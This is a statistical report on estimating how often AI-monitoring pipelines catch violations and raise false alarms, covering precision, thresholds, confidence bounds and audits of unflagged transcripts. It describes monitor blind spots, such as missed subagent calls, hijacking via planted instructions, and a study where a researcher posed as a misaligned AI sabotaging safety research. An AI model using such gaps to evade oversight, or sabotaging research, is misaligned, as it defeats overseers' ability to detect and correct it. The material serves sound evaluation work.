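# Estimating detection and false-alarm rates for the audit and monitoring of AI systems

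## What is being estimated: detection rate, false-alarm rate and audit rate

Companies monitor the AI systems they run by searching records of the systems' actions for unwanted behaviour. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can reveal, among other things, mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A large deployment produces far more records than people can read, so software does most of the searching and people check a small part of what it finds. Both the software and the people miss some unwanted behaviour and raise alarms over some harmless behaviour. Nobody knows the number of misses, so companies have to estimate it from incomplete data.

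In this report, a transcript is the record of one task or conversation, and a violation is an instance of the behaviour the operator wants to find.

### From transcript to reviewer

When the AI system finishes a task, the operator stores the transcript. A monitor, often another AI model, reads the transcript and scores how suspicious it is. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor flags the transcript.

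Further automated filters may re-examine flagged transcripts and discard those that look harmless before a person sees them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers ahead of the human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human reviewers then read the remaining transcripts and judge whether each contains a violation. An operator can also send them a random sample of unflagged transcripts to check for violations the monitor missed.

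As a running example, suppose a deployment produces 1,000,000 transcripts a month and 100 of them contain a violation. The monitor flags 80 of those 100. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, or about 5,000.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 5,000 | 5,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 994,900 | 994,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate (also called recall, sensitivity or true positive rate) is the share of violations that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags, here 0.5%. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither changes merely because violations become rarer or more common.

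Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a violation. Calculated from the table's row of flagged transcripts, it is 80 of 5,080, or 1.6%. Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that contain a violation, here one in 10,000.

The audit rate is the probability that a transcript goes to a reviewer. The operator sets it, unlike the other quantities, and can choose different rates for different kinds of transcript. If people read every flagged transcript and one in 1,000 of the rest, they would read about 6,075 transcripts a month, an overall audit rate of 0.6%.

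Operators see only part of this table. The monitor's logs give the row totals, and if reviewers read every flagged transcript without error, they can split the top row into 80 violations and 5,000 false alarms. They still don't know how many violations are in the bottom row, which the monitor didn't flag. The detection rate is 80% if the monitor missed 20 violations but only 8% if it missed 920. The false-alarm rate is about 0.5% in either case (5,000 out of roughly a million), because nearly all transcripts are harmless.

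### Precision and the base rate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, connects precision to the other three quantities. The probability that a flagged transcript contains a violation equals the probability that a transcript has both a violation and a flag, divided by the probability that it has a flag at all. Flags come either from violations or from harmless transcripts, so the denominator has two parts:

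precision = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ [(prevalence × detection rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

With the numbers of the running example, this is (0.0001 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.0001 × 0.8) + (0.9999 × 0.005)], or 0.0157. The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the monitor reads a transcript, the odds that the transcript contains a violation are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 0.8 ÷ 0.005 = 160. The odds become 160 to 9,999, so although a flag is strong evidence, the monitor still flags about 62 harmless transcripts for each violation it detects.

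If prevalence falls tenfold while both rates stay the same, there are 10 violations in the month, and the monitor flags 8 of them along with the same 5,000 harmless transcripts. Precision drops to 8 in 5,008, or 0.16%. Reviewers now read 626 flags for each violation they find, up from about 64, although the monitor is as good as before. A fall in precision is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has got worse.

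Security researchers met this problem before anyone monitored language models. Axelsson (1999) applied the argument to intrusion detection, the search for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance. Under his assumptions, it had to be on the order of one in 100,000 for alarms to be of much use. In the running example, with the detection rate still at 80%, half of all flags would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell from one in 200 to about one in 12,500.

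Precision measured on a test set rarely holds in deployment, because test sets contain so many violations. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a pool of agent runs in which 144 of 165 had failed. For a detector that catches 63.2% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate, the same paper calculates a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents. They found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the F1 score, a common summary that averages precision with the detection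 rate, has the same problem.

The false-alarm rate is an average over the harmless transcripts in the data, so it depends on which kinds are included. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied the share of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. One detector's precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. A monitor that rarely raises false alarms on customer-service chats may often raise them on legitimate security work, so its overall false-alarm rate depends on how much of each the deployment handles.

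### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate depend on its threshold. If the operator in the running example raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.05% of harmless transcripts, about 500, and catches 50 violations, precision rises to 9%, but the monitor misses 30 more violations. If a lower threshold instead catches 95 violations and flags 5% of harmless transcripts, reviewers would have about 50,000 flags to check each month.

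The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores rank cases no better than chance, and 1 means every violation scores higher than every harmless case.

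AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator could use. Because violations are rare, nearly all flagged transcripts are harmless, so the number of transcripts reviewers can read limits the false-alarm rate. If they can read about 5,000 a month in the running example, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.5%, and only the leftmost 0.5% of the ROC curve is usable. Suppose one monitor scores 5,000 harmless transcripts above every violation and ranks everything else perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.995, but reviewers who read its 5,000 highest-scoring transcripts find no violations. A second monitor that puts 80 of the 100 violations at the very top and ranks the other 20 at random among the harmless transcripts would be far more useful to the operator, although its AUROC is only 0.90.

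Real monitors show milder versions of this. Gao tested monitors that combine a model's internal activations with its visible text. On one benchmark, such a monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64.2% of cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On another, the AUROC was lower, at 0.935, but the detection rate was higher, at 71.9%. The gap was widest on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. An activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, also at the 5% setting. Part of that gap arises because the AUROC was calculated on single attempts, while the false-alarm rate was set for groups of ten. Gao also considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion.

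A threshold set for a given false-alarm rate can produce a different rate on new data. In the same AgentDojo test, thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0%. Some monitors cannot reach a low false-alarm rate because they use only a few distinct scores. If 1% of harmless transcripts receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags something flags at least that 1%, which is 10,000 transcripts in the running example. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this minimum a saturation floor.

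### Monitor, pipeline, coverage and frequency

The detection rate of the whole pipeline is the share of violations that a reviewer ends up recognising. It cannot be higher than the monitor's detection rate, because later stages can only lose violations that the monitor flagged. If the filters in the running example discard 10 of the 80 flagged violations and reviewers recognise 63 of the remaining 70, the monitor detects 80% of violations but the pipeline detects only 63%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, criticises the AI developer Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human.

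The difference can be very large when people review few of the flags. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and its staff review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the operator in the running example reviewed flags at that rate and picked them at random, reviewers would read two or three flags a month and find a violation about once every two years. Filters that pick out the worst cases do better than random choice, but the monitor's detection rate doesn't measure how much better.

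Coverage, the share of traffic that the monitor reads, is a separate quantity. The running example assumes full coverage. If the monitor read only 90% of transcripts and violations were spread evenly, it would flag 72 of the 100, and fewer if violations were concentrated in the part it did not read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports a real case, in which the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring had missed all calls to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats coverage and the ability to detect as two distinct claims that a developer should have to support.

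The frequency of violations is separate from these quantities, and an operator needs an estimate of the pipeline's detection rate to infer it from the count of confirmed cases. Eighty confirmed violations in a month could mean that 100 occurred, if the pipeline detects 80% of them, or that 1,000 occurred, if it detects 8%. If the count doubles the next month, the system may be behaving worse or the monitor may have improved.

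### The unit of counting

All the figures above are based on counts of transcripts. An operator could equally count single actions within a transcript, or the accounts that transcripts belong to, and every number would change.

Suppose that each transcript contains 20 actions, and that the monitor scores them one at a time and flags a transcript if it flags any action in it. If false alarms are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per transcript corresponds to 0.025% per action. If each account produces 20 transcripts, an account whose transcripts are all harmless has a 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%, chance of having at least one flagged. The same monitor therefore has a false-alarm rate of 0.025% per action, 0.5% per transcript and 9.5% per account. In Gao's general formula, a rate of p for each of n independent opportunities becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the whole, so 5% per opportunity grows to 40%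 over ten.

False alarms on different calls are usually not independent, because some harmless transcripts look suspicious from beginning to end. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured this effect using a probe trained to detect an agent leaking information. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, independent alarms would have flagged about 69% of episodes (whole runs of the agent), but the actual figure was 59% because the alarms clustered. Which rate matters depends on what a flag triggers. The rate per call determines reviewers' workload if each flag sends them one call, whereas the rate per episode determines how much work the monitor interrupts if a flag halts the agent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accordingly defines a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

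The detection rate also depends on the unit counted. If the 100 violations come from 100 different accounts, the monitor catches about 80 of the accounts through their violations. If they come from ten accounts with ten violations each, and detections are independent, the monitor almost certainly catches all ten accounts. But an account holder who finds a trick that the monitor cannot detect may repeat it ten times, and the monitor will then miss all ten violations.

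### Where the errors come from

Estimates of these rates can go wrong for several reasons, even when the operator has settled the definitions. Test cases are often few. A monitor that catches 16 of 20 test violations has an observed detection rate of 80%, but the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Reviewers also never see most transcripts, including the ones with violations the monitor missed. In the running example, these are so rare that a random audit of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would most likely find none.

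Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when real violations are rare. If they wrongly judge 1% of the 5,000 harmless flags to be violations, they add 50 false violations to the 80 real ones. An analyst who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval every week, and acts the first time it crosses some limit, has much more than a 5% chance of error. The rates also change when the developer updates the model or the monitor, or when users turn to new tasks, so last quarter's estimate may be out of date. And many estimates of the detection rate rely on seeded test cases, which are violations that staff create on purpose and place among the transcripts. If those are easier to spot than real violations, the estimated detection rate will be too high, and adding more test cases of the same kind will not correct it.

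## Confidence bounds from a limited number of test cases

Suppose a monitor flags 45 of 50 test violations, an observed detection rate of 90%. To calculate which true detection rates are compatible with that count, an analyst needs a model of the test.

The usual model treats each test violation as an independent trial that the monitor flags with the same probability p, the true detection rate. The number of flags in n trials then has a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly x flags is C(n, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x cases out of n. The same model works for false alarms, with harmless test transcripts in place of violations.

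A method for computing 95% confidence intervals is meant to produce intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The method's coverage is the share of tests in which they actually do.

### The textbook interval and its failures

Most textbooks teach the Wald interval, which is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 45 of 50, it runs from 81.7% to 98.3%. The formula replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve and estimates the curve's width from the observed rate. Both steps work badly near 0% and 100%, where operators hope the false-alarm rate and the detection rate will be, respectively. If the monitor flags 49 of 50, the interval extends to 101.9%. If it flags all 50, the interval has zero width, even though 50 detections don't prove that the monitor never misses.

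Large samples don't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the Wald interval for a true rate of 0.5%, the false-alarm rate in the running example. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from tests that produce exactly one event, about 15% of all tests at this rate. With 591 trials, the interval calculated from one event reaches just past 0.5%, and with 592 it stops just short. A common rule of thumb allows the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can be as low as 87.5% under that rule, even in very large samples.

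The same problem affects tests of AI systems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals of this type had 92.5% coverage with 100 test questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations of classifiers with high detection rates, tested on fewer than 50 cases, in which coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less.

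### The exact interval and the Wilson interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution directly. For 45 detections in 50 cases, its lower end is 78.2%, the detection rate at which the probability of 45 or more detections is 2.5%. Its upper end is 96.7%, the rate at which the probability of 45 or fewer is 2.5%. Software computes both ends as quantiles of beta distributions. For x detections in n cases, the lower end is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper end is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

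The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but calculates its width from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every p for which the distance between p̂ and p is at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives

[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

Because z² is close to 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the rate the operator would get after adding two flagged cases and two missed ones, which pulls the interval away from 100%.

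| 95% interval | 45 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 81.7% to 98.3% | 94.1% to 101.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 78.6% to 95.7% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 78.2% to 96.7% | 89.4% to 99.9% | 92.9% to 100% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Its coverage is often much higher than 95%, and Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" for users who don't need a strict guarantee. They recommend the Wilson interval as one of two options for 40 or fewer cases, and Bowyer and colleagues also prefer it to the exact interval. The Wilson interval's coverage averages close to 95%, but it can be lower at particular rates. It falls to 83.8% when the true rate is so small that a test produces about 0.18 events on average.

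### One-sided bounds and the number of cases

An operator who claims that a monitor is good enough needs a lower bound on its detection rate and an upper bound on its false-alarm rate. The claim that it detects at least 80% of violations is still true if the true rate is 98%, so only errors in one direction matter. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error in that direction, while a two-sided interval splits it between both. If the monitor detects 45 of 50 test violations, the exact lower bound is 80.1% when one-sided and 78.2% when two-sided.

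The exact method is the better choice for such claims. Brown and colleagues note that the skewness of the binomial distribution can matter more for one-sided intervals than for two-sided ones. For example, when a test of 49 harmless cases produces no false alarms, the one-sided Wilson upper bound is 5.2% and the exact bound is 5.9%. If the true rate is just above 5.2%, such a test has a 7% chance of producing no false alarms, so the Wilson bound is too low more often than the stated 5%. At 45 of 50, the exact lower bound is only slightly below the Wilson bound of 80.8%.

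When a test produces no false alarms, the exact upper bound on the false-alarm rate has a simple formula. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples above 30. With no false alarms in 50 cases, the exact bound is 5.8% and the rule of three gives 6%. The same formula bounds the miss rate, so a monitor that catches 50 of 50 test violations has a detection rate of at least 94.2%, with 95% confidence.

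The same calculation gives the number of test cases needed to support a claim. The table lists the minimum number for each claim at 95% confidence, depending on how many errors occur.

| Claim about detection | Equivalent claim about false alarms | No errors | 1 error | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | At most 20% | 14 | 22 | 50 |
| At least 90% | At most 10% | 29 | 46 | 103 |
| At least 95% | At most 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 |
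| At least 99% | At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good monitor can easily fail a test that small. A monitor with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 violations, which it must do to support the claim of 90%. Its chance of passing rises to 59% with 103 cases and up to five misses allowed. The operator should choose the number of cases and allowed misses before the test, because extending a failed test until it passes invalidates the confidence bound.

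An operator who wants a precise estimate needs more cases than these. Anglin calculates that estimating a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 145 violations, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes 562. Only violations count towards these numbers, so in the running example a random sample would need about 1.45 million transcripts to include 145 of them. This is why operators create violations for testing.

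Harmless transcripts are plentiful, but useful claims about false alarms concern much smaller rates. It takes 598 clean cases to show that the rate is at most 0.5%, and 5,990 to show that it is at most 0.05%. A clean result also does little to distinguish between rates far below its bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a safety test of 520 prompts with no harmful output, for which the exact upper bound is 0.57%. This result is 0.77 times as probable if the true rate is 0.1% as it is if the true rate is 0.05%, so it hardly changes the odds between the two.

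### A small test of human auditors

Realistic tests are often small because each case takes days of work. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether people can recognise sabotaged research. One researcher, playing the part of a misaligned AI, carried out ten new AI safety projects honestly, then repeated nine of them while trying to distort the main conclusion. The researcher repeated three of the nine twice, which gave 10 honest transcripts and 12 sabotaged ones.

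Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of active work. They could read the full research record, use AI assistants and run experiments. The organisers told them that each transcript had a 50% chance of containing sabotage, and the auditors reported their own probability after investigating. The study gives the number of audits in which this reported probability was at or above each of several thresholds. The exact 95% intervals below assume that the audits are independent.

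| Auditor's probability of sabotage | Sabotaged, flagged | Honest, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55: 82% (69% to 91%) | 36 of 49: 73% (59% to 85%) |
| 50% | 30 of 55: 55% (41% to 68%) | 17 of 49: 35% (22% to 50%) |
| 70% | 12 of 55: 22% (12% to 35%) | 10 of 49: 20% (10% to 34%) |

At the 50% threshold, a flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1.57. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of transcripts were sabotaged and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1.6% of flags would be correct. Combining the least and most favourable ends of the confidence intervals for the two rates gives a range of 0.8% to 3.1%. More data would therefore be unlikely to show that the procedure is useful at that prevalence, though the auditors might behave differently if they expected sabotage to be rare.

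At a threshold of 90%, the auditors flagged two of the 55 sabotaged assignments and none of the 49 honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues warn that zero false positives in 49 does not establish a false-alarm rate of zero, and they decline to calculate precision from it. A rate of zero would make every flag correct at any prevalence, but the exact upper bound on the rate is 5.9%. At that rate, only 0.6% of flags would be correct if 1% of transcripts were sabotaged, and the running example would produce about 59,000 false alarms a month.

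### Bounding a whole pipeline

A pipeline's detection rate is the product of its stages' rates, as long as each rate refers to the violations that reach that stage. Suppose a monitor flags 45 of 50 test violations and reviewers recognise 30 of 55, the rate at which the auditors flagged sabotage. The point estimate for the pipeline is then 0.90 × 0.545 = 0.49.

For a lower bound with 95% confidence, the operator can split the 5% chance of error equally between the two stages. The exact lower bounds with 97.5% confidence are 0.782 for the monitor and 0.406 for the reviewers. Each has at most a 2.5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high is at most 5%. If neither bound is too high, the pipeline detects at least 0.782 × 0.406 = 0.32 of violations. Multiplying two 95% bounds would give 0.34, but would guarantee only 90% confidence.

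The gap between estimate and bound grows with the number of stages. If a pipeline had four stages and each passed on 45 of 50 test violations, the point estimate would be 66% and the joint lower bound 34%. Part of this gap is excess caution, because the stages are unlikely to all be at their worst plausible rates at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a University of Strathclyde paper, makes the same objection to combining bounds from the rule of three.

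Testing the pipeline end to end avoids the problem. If the operator sends 50 violations through all the stages and reviewers recognise 25 at the end, the 95% lower bound is 38%. This is higher than 32%, even though the test uses 50 cases instead of 105.

End-to-end tests also allow for dependence between stages. If the operator tested the reviewers on a general set of violations, the product rule may not hold, because the violations that a monitor flags may be easier or harder for reviewers than average. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses Fréchet bounds, which hold under any dependence, to bound the probability that two controls both fail. The same bounds imply that two stages with success rates a and b both succeed at least a + b − 1 of the time. With the lower bounds above, the pipeline's guaranteed detection rate is only 19%.

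### When an interval is too narrow

All these methods assume independent trials, and test cases often violate that assumption. Staff may write ten scenarios and make five variants of each. If the monitor misses one variant, it will probably miss others from the same scenario, so these 50 cases contain less information than 50 independent ones.

Anglin describes a standard correction that divides the number of cases by the design effect to get an effective sample size. The design effect is 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0.5 in the example, the design effect is 3, and the 50 cases are equivalent to about 17 independent cases. The Wilson interval for a 90% detection rate then widens from 79%–96% to 68%–97%. With only ten scenarios, ρ is also uncertain, and Anglin finds that accurate intervals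 need a further adjustment for the small number of clusters. This adjustment lowers the bottom of the interval to 63%.

Corrections this large are common in AI evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors that account for related questions can be more than three times as large as naive ones. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning, resampling whole groups of related trials widened confidence intervals by a median factor of 4.1 across four models.

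The choice of what to count has the same effect when no events are observed. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms on 20 physical components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gives zero of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats this figure as descriptive only. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar difficulties in developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and the denominator in an Anthropic result was the number of tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used directly as the number of independent trials.

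The audits in the auditors' study are clustered in several ways. The 104 audits cover only 22 transcripts from ten projects, some auditors did as many as ten audits, and one person carried out all the sabotage. Two of the sabotaged transcripts are nearly identical. Shenoy and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random resamples of the data. For the AUROC of 0.59, resampling projects alone gave a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.71, and resampling both projects and auditors gave 0.37 to 0.77. The exact intervals in the table above are therefore probably too narrow. The 49 honest assignments cover only ten transcripts. In the extreme case where all audits of a transcript agree, zero false alarms in 49 audits is equivalent to zero in ten, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate rises from 5.9% to 26%.

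Choosing the threshold on the test data creates a different bias. A useless monitor that gives every transcript a random score has, on average, equal detection and false-alarm rates at any threshold fixed beforehand. But if an analyst tests it on 50 violations and 50 harmless transcripts, then picks the threshold with the largest gap in the monitor's favour, there is a 49% chance that the observed detection rate will exceed the false-alarm rate by at least 12 points, and a 14% chance that it will do so by at least 20. An ordinary interval calculated at that threshold does not account for this search. The analyst should choose the threshold on one set of cases and calculate the bounds on another.

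The same applies to a monitor's prompt. Shenoy and colleagues developed the prompts for their AI auditors on four of the ten projects, so they repeated the comparison on the other six. The AUROC of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79. This gives no sign that developing the prompts on the four projects had inflated it, but the other six may have been easier for the model.

Analysts can also go wrong by dividing the data into many groups. If an operator calculates a separate 95% bound for each of 20 types of violation, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64% if the results are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowance by the number of bounds, leaving 0.25% for each. Detecting all 50 test cases of one type then supports a detection rate of at least 88.7%, down from 94.2%. Small groups also produce striking results by chance, especially when someone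 selects them after seeing the results. Shenoy and colleagues report that no human or AI auditor identified how the sabotage worked in the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to detect. They note that this is a small, selected set and don't conclude that such attacks are undetectable.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis describes uncertainty about the detection rate with a probability distribution. The analyst chooses a prior before the test and updates it with the results. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is convenient because it acts like earlier test results with *a* violations flagged and *b* missed. After *x* flags in *n* cases, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*).

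With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every detection rate is equally plausible. Detecting 45 of 50 test cases then gives a posterior of Beta(46, 6), which has a mean of 88.5% and a central 95% range of 78.6% to 95.6%. The rate has a 95% probability of being above 80.5%, which is close to the exact lower confidence bound of 80.1%. That probability is for this monitor, given the prior, whereas the 95% in a confidence bound describes how often the method gives a correct bound over repeated tests.

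Posterior distributions are also easier to combine. For the two-stage pipeline, an analyst can draw a rate from each stage's posterior, multiply the two, and repeat many times. With uniform priors, 95% of the products are above about 0.38, compared with the joint bound of 0.32. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals partly because they extend to clustered questions and composite scores. The intervals also had good coverage in their simulations, although the main simulation drew true rates from the same uniform distribution that the intervals used as a prior.

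Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, add that a cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. Their example is a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after the test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. Entering the rule-of-three bound on the false-positive rate into Bayes' rule gave the child about a 2% chance of having the disorder. Using the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice instead gave about 5%. The same problem arises in monitoring, where an upper bound on the false-alarm rate is cautious as a description of the monitor but lowers the calculated chance that a flag is real.

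The weakness of the Bayesian approach is that its results are sensitive to the prior when counts are near zero. For zero false alarms in 49 cases, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 5.8%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard way to express ignorance, but it gives 3.8%. Winkler and colleagues show that other supposedly neutral priors can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that analysts should use real prior knowledge. In their example of a drug with no serious reactions in 167 patients, using such knowledge lowered the limit from 1.8% to 0.11%.

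Using a prior is reasonable when it rests on good evidence, but a developer's confidence in its own monitor may not. If a monitor catches 8 of 10 test violations, the exact lower bound is 49%. With a Beta(19, 1) prior, equivalent to 19 successes in 20 earlier cases, the Bayesian lower limit is 80%. Outsiders can check the exact bound from the test counts alone, but to accept the Bayesian limit they also have to accept the prior. A developer who uses a prior in a safety claim should therefore publish it, along with the evidence for it and the exact bound.

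## Estimating what the monitor misses

The confidence bounds above are calculated from a set of known violations. In live traffic, an operator knows of a violation only if someone has read the transcript, and reviewers mostly read what the monitor flags. In the running example, reading every flagged transcript reveals all the false alarms but none of the 20 misses among the 994,920 unflagged transcripts.

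*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reviews of flagged items alone put no limit on the number of misses. Two deployments could have identical flagged transcripts even if every unflagged transcript were harmless in one and contained a violation in the other. An operator who reads only flagged transcripts would calculate the same bound for both, so a bound that is correct in both must allow for all 994,920 unflagged transcripts to be misses. A smaller bound requires reviews of unflagged transcripts or an assumption about what they contain.

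A monitor that raises no flags is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge checking transaction agents in production caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper concludes that a 0% failure rate measured by a judge puts no bound on the true rate without independent human labels.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests, because doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal result. Verification bias arises when a test's result influences which cases get a definitive check, and the analyst then uses only the checked cases. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking only positive cases makes both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate look too high. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals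 that found the bias in 54% of them.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients scanned for cancer.

| | Biopsy finds disease | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan (100 patients) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Normal scan (400 patients) | 5 | 35 | 360 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy and only a tenth of those with normal scans did, so missed cancers are badly underrepresented. To correct for this, Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983 applying the disease rate among biopsied patients with each scan result to all patients with that result. That gives about 67 detected cancers (100 × 50/75) and 50 missed ones (400 × 5/40). The corrected detection rate is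 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 42% to 9%.

For a monitor, the corrected detection rate is

(F × f) ÷ (F × f + U × u),

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, and f and u are the shares of reviewed transcripts in each group that contain a violation. The correction assumes that, within each group, the reviewed transcripts are representative of the rest. A random audit ensures this. If reviewers instead choose unflagged transcripts that customers have complained about, u will probably be too high and the corrected detection rate too low.

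An operator with several monitors can apply the same idea to each combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this extension for three screening tests. Reviewers also have to apply the same standard to every group. If experts study the flagged transcripts but only skim the unflagged ones, they will overlook some misses, and the formula can't correct for that.

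A more serious weakness is that the corrected rate can depend on one or two cases. In the scan example, it would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one and 100% if they had found none. The problem is far worse in the running example, where the true detection rate is 80%. Suppose reviewers read every flagged transcript and 1,000 random unflagged ones. About 98% of the time they find no misses, and the corrected rate is 100%. If they find one, it stands for 995 transcripts and the rate drops to 7.4%, and more misses would lower it further.

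Cronin and Vickers tested the correction in simulations of 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom received the definitive check. Five runs on the same patients gave corrected AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.85, when the true value was 0.75. Over 2,000 runs, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Checking more patients didn't help if few of the extra patients had low test scores. The correction is much more stable when a study finds many missed cases. In one heart-disease study that found 32 missed cases, the corrected detection rate was 65%. It would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

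### What a random audit can prove

When an audit finds no misses, an upper bound on the number of misses is more informative than the corrected detection-rate estimate of 100%. If reviewers find no violations in 1,000 random unflagged transcripts, the exact 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.299%. Across all 994,920 unflagged transcripts, that allows for about 2,980 misses. With 80 confirmed detections, the operator can claim a detection rate of at least 80 ÷ (80 + 2,980), or 2.6%.

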